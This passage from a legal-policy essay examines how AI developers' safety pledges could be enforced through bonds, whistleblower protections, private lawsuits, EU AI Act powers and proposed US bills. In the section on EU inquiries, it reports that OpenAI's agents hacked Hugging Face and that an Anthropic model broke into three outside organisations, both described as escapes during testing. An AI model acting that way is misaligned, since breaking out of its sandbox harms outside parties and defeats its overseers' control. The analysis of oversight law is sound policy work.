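A bond would avoid the problem of collecting the money. The developer would deposit the $200 million with an independent trustee and lose it if an agreed expert found a breach. A 1977 law already requires American coal companies to post a similar bond before strip mining, to pay for restoring the land if they don't do it themselves. With such a bond, the couple in *Peevyhouse* might have had their farm restored instead of receiving $300. If tying up the money costs 5 percent a year, the bond would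 cost the AI developer $10 million a year, which seems affordable for a company with billions in revenue.

Few companies will volunteer for this without something in return. Ball (2025) proposes that government-authorised private bodies certify developers that opt in, and that certified developers receive protection from liability when customers misuse their models. Losing that protection for breaking the rules would resemble forfeiting a bond. The loss would matter to the company immediately, because its insurers and investors would notice, but nobody would collect any money until a customer had misused a model and hurt someone.

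An Illinois bill offers protection on much easier terms. According to its synopsis, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would shield a developer from liability for critical harms if it published a safety protocol and a transparency report and did not cause the harms intentionally or recklessly. The synopsis does not list following the protocol as a condition. The bill would therefore reward a company for making a promise, and victims would have to prove that breaking it was reckless.

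### The employee who reports a skipped test

SB 53 already contains one private right to sue. A developer can't punish certain employees for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An employee who faces retaliation can ask a court for an injunction and recover her lawyers' fees. If she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

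An employee who sues over her job rather than the pledge has an obvious personal loss, so she has no trouble with standing. Her right to sue may still be the most useful one for enforcing pledges, because hardly anyone outside a company can know at the time that managers have cancelled a test.

The right covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors from the bill before passing it. KKC, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, criticises SB 53's narrow definitions of protected reports and covered employees. An engineer outside the safety team may have to rely on California's general whistleblower statute, which LawAI, a legal research institute, says protects only reports of violations of law. SB 53 helps her indirectly by making it a violation of law to break a framework.

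A proposed federal law, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would also protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger when no law had been broken. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try* calls that distinction critical because many serious AI risks aren't yet illegal. But Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill could leave out evaluators whom developers hire to test their models, and employees who report violations of state AI law. These two groups are among the most likely to know that a developer skipped a test.

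### The case against private suits

In *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, a 2025 paper for the Progressive Policy Institute, Goldberg and Hansen argue that only officials should enforce AI regulations. Both work at Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a law firm that often defends companies. Their main objection to private enforcement is that lawyers who keep part of the penalties look for widespread technical violations instead of serious ones. They mention a woman who filed more than 600 disability lawsuits over hotels' websites without intending to stay at the hotels.

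BIPA is their main example. Illinois had nine BIPA cases in the year before *Rosenbach* and 134 in the year after. White Castle faced up to $17 billion in damages for scanning the fingerprints of 9,500 employees, because each scan counted as a separate violation. A study by Chamber of Progress, the technology trade group that later opposed SB 53, found that BIPA class actions paid plaintiffs an average of $506 each and their lawyers $11.5 million.

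That last comparison is a bit misleading because it sets one person's payment against the fee for the whole case. In a class of 50,000, the plaintiffs would receive $25.3 million in total and the lawyers about 31 percent of the combined amount. White Castle's maximum liability of $17 billion is a real problem, but legislators can fix it. In 2024 Illinois limited each person to one recovery, which at $1,000 each would reduce that maximum to $9.5 million.

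Companies may also settle claims that they would probably win. Suppose a developer has a 90 percent chance of winning, but a trial would cost it $5 million and losing would cost another $100 million. Its expected cost is $15 million, so it should accept any settlement below that. The plaintiff's lawyer knows this too and can make money from a weak case. Goldberg and Hansen warn that a class settlement might even stop people who are injured later from suing. Subscribers would make a bad bargain if they took $5 each for a skipped test and gave up their claims over an attack that the test might have prevented.

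Officials can investigate before they sue and can let a company correct an honest mistake. Goldberg and Hansen report that 75 percent of businesses complied after Bonta's office sent them notices under California's privacy law. Private suits would also put the same framework before many judges. If one judge accepted OpenAI's reading of "in conjunction with" and another rejected it, the company could face conflicting orders about a single model.

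Perhaps the most serious worry is that companies would promise less. Most pledges go further than the law requires, so a developer can avoid being sued over a test by not promising to run it. If breaking a specific promise could cost $100 million, lawyers would replace "we will test" with "we may consider testing". Outsiders would learn less about what the company does, and its safety staff would lose a promise they could hold managers to. OpenAI moved to vaguer wording for its official framework when it risked at most $1 million per violation under SB 53.

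### How a law could limit the damage

Some of these objections are much weaker when the defendants are AI developers. SB 53's main duties apply only to large developers, which can afford to defend a weak case better than a small hotel can. Goldberg and Hansen also say that injured people can already sue, but that doesn't help when nobody is injured yet or when the injury would bankrupt the company. They also argue that using AI shouldn't lead to financial penalties unless someone used it maliciously and caused specific harm. Under that rule, even the attorney general couldn't fine a developer for cancelling a test, so their argument is partly against any enforcement of pledges before harm occurs.

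Laidlaw's arrangement with South Carolina is a good reason not to rely only on officials. A statute could give officials the first chance to act, as the Clean Water Act does, and let a private plaintiff continue if they do nothing or settle for too little. It could also send all the suits to one court to reduce conflicting rulings, and provide that a settlement over a skipped test doesn't release claims for later injuries.

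The division of the money matters a great deal for the quality of the cases. Existing laws would divide a $10 million recovery roughly as follows:

| Model | Private plaintiffs | Government |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed damages, as in BIPA | $10 million, less lawyers' fees | Nothing |
| False Claims Act, government doesn't join | $2.5–3 million | $7–7.5 million |
| Proposition 65 penalties | $2.5 million | $7.5 million |
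| Clean Water Act penalties | Nothing beyond legal costs | $10 million |

The Clean Water Act's division seems the best fit for safety pledges. A watchdog that wants the promised test done can afford to sue if it recovers its costs when it wins, and a lawyer seeking a windfall has less reason to sue. The lawyer might still threaten a suit to get a quick settlement that covers his fees, so a judge should have to approve any settlement.

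Kierans and colleagues argue that companies already have a legal reason to promise less, because public safety commitments can strengthen negligence claims against them. A private right to sue would make that reason stronger. Legislators could respond by requiring the promises. SB 53 already makes large developers publish frameworks, and a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would do the same nationally, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. But a duty to publish doesn't prevent vague wording. In *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Ayobami (2025) proposes that regulators define the risk levels and the steps a developer must take at each one. A company couldn't then escape a suit by editing its framework, but the plaintiff would be enforcing a government rule rather than a pledge.

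## Government power to block a model: EU law and the 2026 US bills

A regulator that can block a model's release does not need an injured plaintiff or a lawsuit. It can demand the results of a promised test and keep the model off the market if the developer has none. The European Commission has had such a power since 2 August 2026, when it gained the right to enforce the EU's AI Act against general-purpose models. Three proposals in the US Congress would create a similar power, but none is law.

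### How the EU can take a model off the market

The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties apply to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

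The Commission enforces them through its AI Office, usually in this order:

1. It sends a request for information. It can fine a company just for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.
2. If the answers don't settle whether the company complied, or if independent scientists advising the office warn of a danger, the office can evaluate the model itself. It can demand access to the model, including its source code.
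3. It can require the company to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. It can fine a company that broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The maximum is 3 percent of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Suppose the Commission asks the hypothetical developer for the results of its biological weapons test, and the company has none. If the company admits this, the AI Office has a good reason to run its own evaluation. Hiding it would be a second violation.

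The Commission's evaluation must have raised a "serious and substantiated concern", however, before it can order a company to reduce a risk. This is a much weaker requirement than a "certainly impending" injury. The company can appeal to the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, which is six times its gain if launching early had earned it €100 million. A company with a turnover of €1 billion and the same gain would owe at most €30 million and keep €70 million. Losing the European market would probably worry both companies more than the fine, although the model would stay available elsewhere, as with the order Hunt wanted for Hawaii.

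### What a developer's own framework counts for

A developer that breaks its own safety framework doesn't automatically violate the AI Act. The Act requires developers to manage systemic risk adequately. One way they can show that they have is by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

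Signatories must write a safety framework, follow it and give the AI Office a copy. They promise to go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable under criteria they have set in advance. Before releasing a model, they also send the office a report on why it meets those criteria.

A signatory that skips a promised test loses its easiest way of showing compliance. It can still argue that it managed the risk adequately by other means, but that is hard to argue if it never measured the risk.

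Rewriting its framework helps a developer less in Europe than in California. Under California's SB 53, a company can remove a test from its framework, publish the change and then lawfully skip the test. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can object that the weaker framework doesn't meet the Act's own standard.

The Commission can also turn a new promise into a legal duty. If a company in talks with the AI Office offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding by a formal decision and close the matter. A developer caught skipping a test could offer to run it, and would then owe the test to a regulator as well as to the public. The regulator could enforce that promise, but this applies only to promises that companies make after a problem has come to the regulator's attention.

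### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first inquiries under these powers concern the break-ins of summer 2026, in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model got into three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

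On 6 December the Commission was still at the first step, "currently assessing" the replies, according to a spokesperson quoted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December or January and said the Commission had asked whether the breaches affected any organisation based in the EU.

More than four months had passed since OpenAI disclosed the attack. That is still quick compared with the lead paint case.

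The Act may not apply at all, because both companies were testing their models when the break-ins happened. It excludes "research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before their release. Some lawyers conclude that the Commission has no power over internal tests.

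The Commission can respond that developers must also assess the systemic risks that may come from "the development" of their models, a phrase that would add very little if nothing before a release counted. Stanciuc reports that Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The exclusion has an exception for tests in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as trials that a company runs outside the laboratory to gather data. The agents did reach the real world, but nobody meant them to leave the laboratory, so the exception does not seem to apply.

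The lawyers' reading seems more natural for an experimental model that the company never sells. It is weaker for a model that later goes on sale, because the developer must then show that it assessed the model's risks, and an escape during testing is hard to leave out of that assessment. If the lawyers are right, the gap is serious, because an escaped experimental model can do as much damage as one on the market, and the Commission can't withdraw a product that nobody is selling.

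### Three American proposals

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in what a developer has to do before a release:

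| | Who tests the model | What can keep it off the market | Probable result of a skipped test |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | A government order | A bad audit report |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Lack of approval | No approval until someone runs the test |
| SAFE AI draft | Government evaluators inside the company | A government order | A civil penalty, or a test by the evaluators |

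Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least demanding, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Trahan first wrote it with a Republican, Jay Obernolte. Their July version would have required a yearly independent audit of developers' compliance, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). The redacted report would have gone to the new regulator, the US attorney general and any state attorneys general who had opted in, so officials might have learned of a cancelled test without relying on the press.

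That version also let a senior official suspend a model's development or deployment, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. A failed audit would show that the company broke its pledge, but it would probably not justify a suspension on its own, because the official would still have to connect the breach to a danger.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. A company's pledge would hardly matter, because if the regulator wanted a biological weapons test, the developer would have to supply one whether or not it had promised to.

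The SAFE AI draft comes from two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. Under the draft, government evaluators would test models both before a company used them internally and before it released them, and the models would have to meet federal standards. Testing before internal use would matter in a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, where outsiders depended on what OpenAI chose to publish.

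The commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of AI research. A limit on the pace of improvement doesn't depend on showing that any one model is dangerous.

The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes mandatory safety frameworks, civil penalties for violations, and emergency orders against models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Jacobs says she wants to ensure that Americans' safety "never depends on a company's promise". A developer that broke its framework could presumably owe a civil penalty even if its model turned out to be harmless.

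The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the draft would not take effect for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the draft's biggest problem. In the meantime, the government would mostly have to rely on a standard much like the one in *TransUnion*, which required the risk to be imminent and substantial, and a missing safety test wouldn't easily meet that standard.

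Only the SAFE AI draft is known to add much for private plaintiffs. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Hugging Face could use that rule, but a bystander unaffected by any model's actions could not.

A developer could challenge a blocking order in federal court. Unless Congress wrote a special procedure, the Administrative Procedure Act would apply, under which judges cancel agency decisions that are arbitrary or go beyond the statute. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges have decided for themselves what a statute means, so they would decide how much danger the law requires before a regulator can block a model. They usually defer to an agency's technical predictions, which would help the regulator if it had run good tests and explained them.

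### Amodei's plan and Anthropic's earlier draft

In November 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei set out his own plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Under his plan, frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their offices. The government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

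The wait would apply even without evidence of danger. It would leave plenty of time for the hypothetical developer's three-week test and remove some of the pressure to cancel it, since rivals would have to wait too. Someone would still have to decide when a model is "much stronger", and a judge would have the same difficulty with the nonprofits' freeze.

A month earlier, Anthropic had been showing lawmakers a much weaker bill. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that a judge could have halted a model only if it posed an imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) argues that the bill might have made a dangerous release harder to stop than it already was. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise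 its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it would revise the bill after the backlash.

Hashim's criticism looks fair when applied to broken pledges. The October draft put the burden of proof on the government, as if it were a plaintiff. A developer that cancelled its biological weapons test would have had little to fear, because that test was the most likely source of the proof the government needed.

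### Who has to prove what

A person who asks a court to stop a release has to prove the danger, while under an approval rule the developer has to show that the model is safe enough. The same evidence can therefore lead to opposite results.

In the earlier disagreement, the bystander's expert puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in 1,000 and the company's expert puts it at 1 in a million. A judge who can't tell which of them is right should refuse an injunction, because the plaintiff hasn't proved her case. But if a regulator approves a model only when the developer shows that the risk is below 1 in 100,000, and it can't tell which expert is right either, it should refuse the release. Skipping the test therefore helps the company in court but hurts it when it needs the regulator's approval.

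In 1938, Congress began requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. The year before, a company had sold an antibacterial medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent without testing its safety, and more than 100 people died. No law had required a test. Officials could seize the medicine only because its label called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and it didn't. California's case against OpenAI has something in common with that seizure, since the attorney general is relying partly on misleading descriptions of the sandboxes.

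Maloy seems to want a similar change for AI. She said developers "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use.

But giving an agency the power to block something doesn't by itself shift the burden of proof. In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the US workplace safety agency had cut the permitted level of benzene, which causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million to 1. The Supreme Court struck down the new limit. The lead opinion said the agency first had to show that the old level posed a significant risk. It suggested that a 1 in 1,000 chance of death might well be significant and that 1 in a billion clearly was not. The bystander's 1 in 200,000 falls in the wide range between those figures.

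The regulator might face the same demand under the FRONTIER Act if Congress didn't specify how much proof is needed to block a model. An approval rule like MONITOR's mostly avoids the problem, because the developer needs the government's approval and the government can wait for better evidence before giving it.

### Capture, mistakes and delay

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The worry is that large developers want rules that only they can afford to follow. A start-up may not survive a 90-day wait that would barely affect Anthropic. SB 53 exempts small developers from its main duties, and Congress could address much of this worry by doing the same, although a small company can also build a dangerous model.

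Capture can also mean that regulated companies persuade officials to ask for less. Anthropic's October draft is a better example of that danger than of the one Sacks described. Independent testers don't remove the danger, especially if developers choose and pay them. American aviation officials let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes. The SAFE AI draft's use of government evaluators looks like the better design, provided the government can hire good ones.

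The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a proposed federal review of models before release would be only as strong as the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that would run it. Without enough staff and tools to keep up with every release, the office would either delay safe models or approve models it hadn't properly examined. But the institute also points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so a government team might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

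Even a competent regulator will make mistakes. Suppose it reviews 20 models a year, one of them dangerous, and it blocks dangerous models 80 percent of the time and safe ones 10 percent of the time. On average it blocks 0.8 dangerous models and 1.9 safe ones a year, so about 70 percent of its blocks are mistakes.

Wrongly blocking some models may still be worthwhile. If each wrongly blocked model costs $500 million in delay, the yearly cost is $950 million. The reviews break even if a dangerous model would otherwise cause about $1.2 billion of expected harm, which is a 0.4 percent chance of the $300 billion disaster. For models less dangerous than that, the argument against delay is stronger, and some of the harm from delay falls on patients waiting for a medicine that a model would have helped discover. A deadline for each review would limit the delay, but an understaffed regulator might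 then approve models it hadn't finished testing.

The Trump administration already runs what Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, calls a de facto licensing system, so rejecting these bills wouldn't necessarily leave a free market. As of mid-October the administration had not published its framework, and it was unclear which models the framework covered. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise this system. Secret rules make favouritism easier and leave a blocked company guessing at what it did wrong, so a statute with published standards would be better even for developers who dislike licensing.

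An approval system would also bring back the problem of standing. If the government blocks a model, the developer loses money and can easily get into court. A bystander would need to show her own injury to challenge the approval of an untested model, and in federal court *Clapper* would again be an obstacle. In the EU, an outsider can generally challenge a Commission decision only if it affects her directly and individually. Officials would therefore expect lawsuits when they block a model and very few when they approve one, which would give them a reason to approve in doubtful cases. Congress could reduce the imbalance by letting state attorneys general challenge approvals, since the Supreme Court was more generous to a state in *Massachusetts v. EPA* than it usually is to private plaintiffs.
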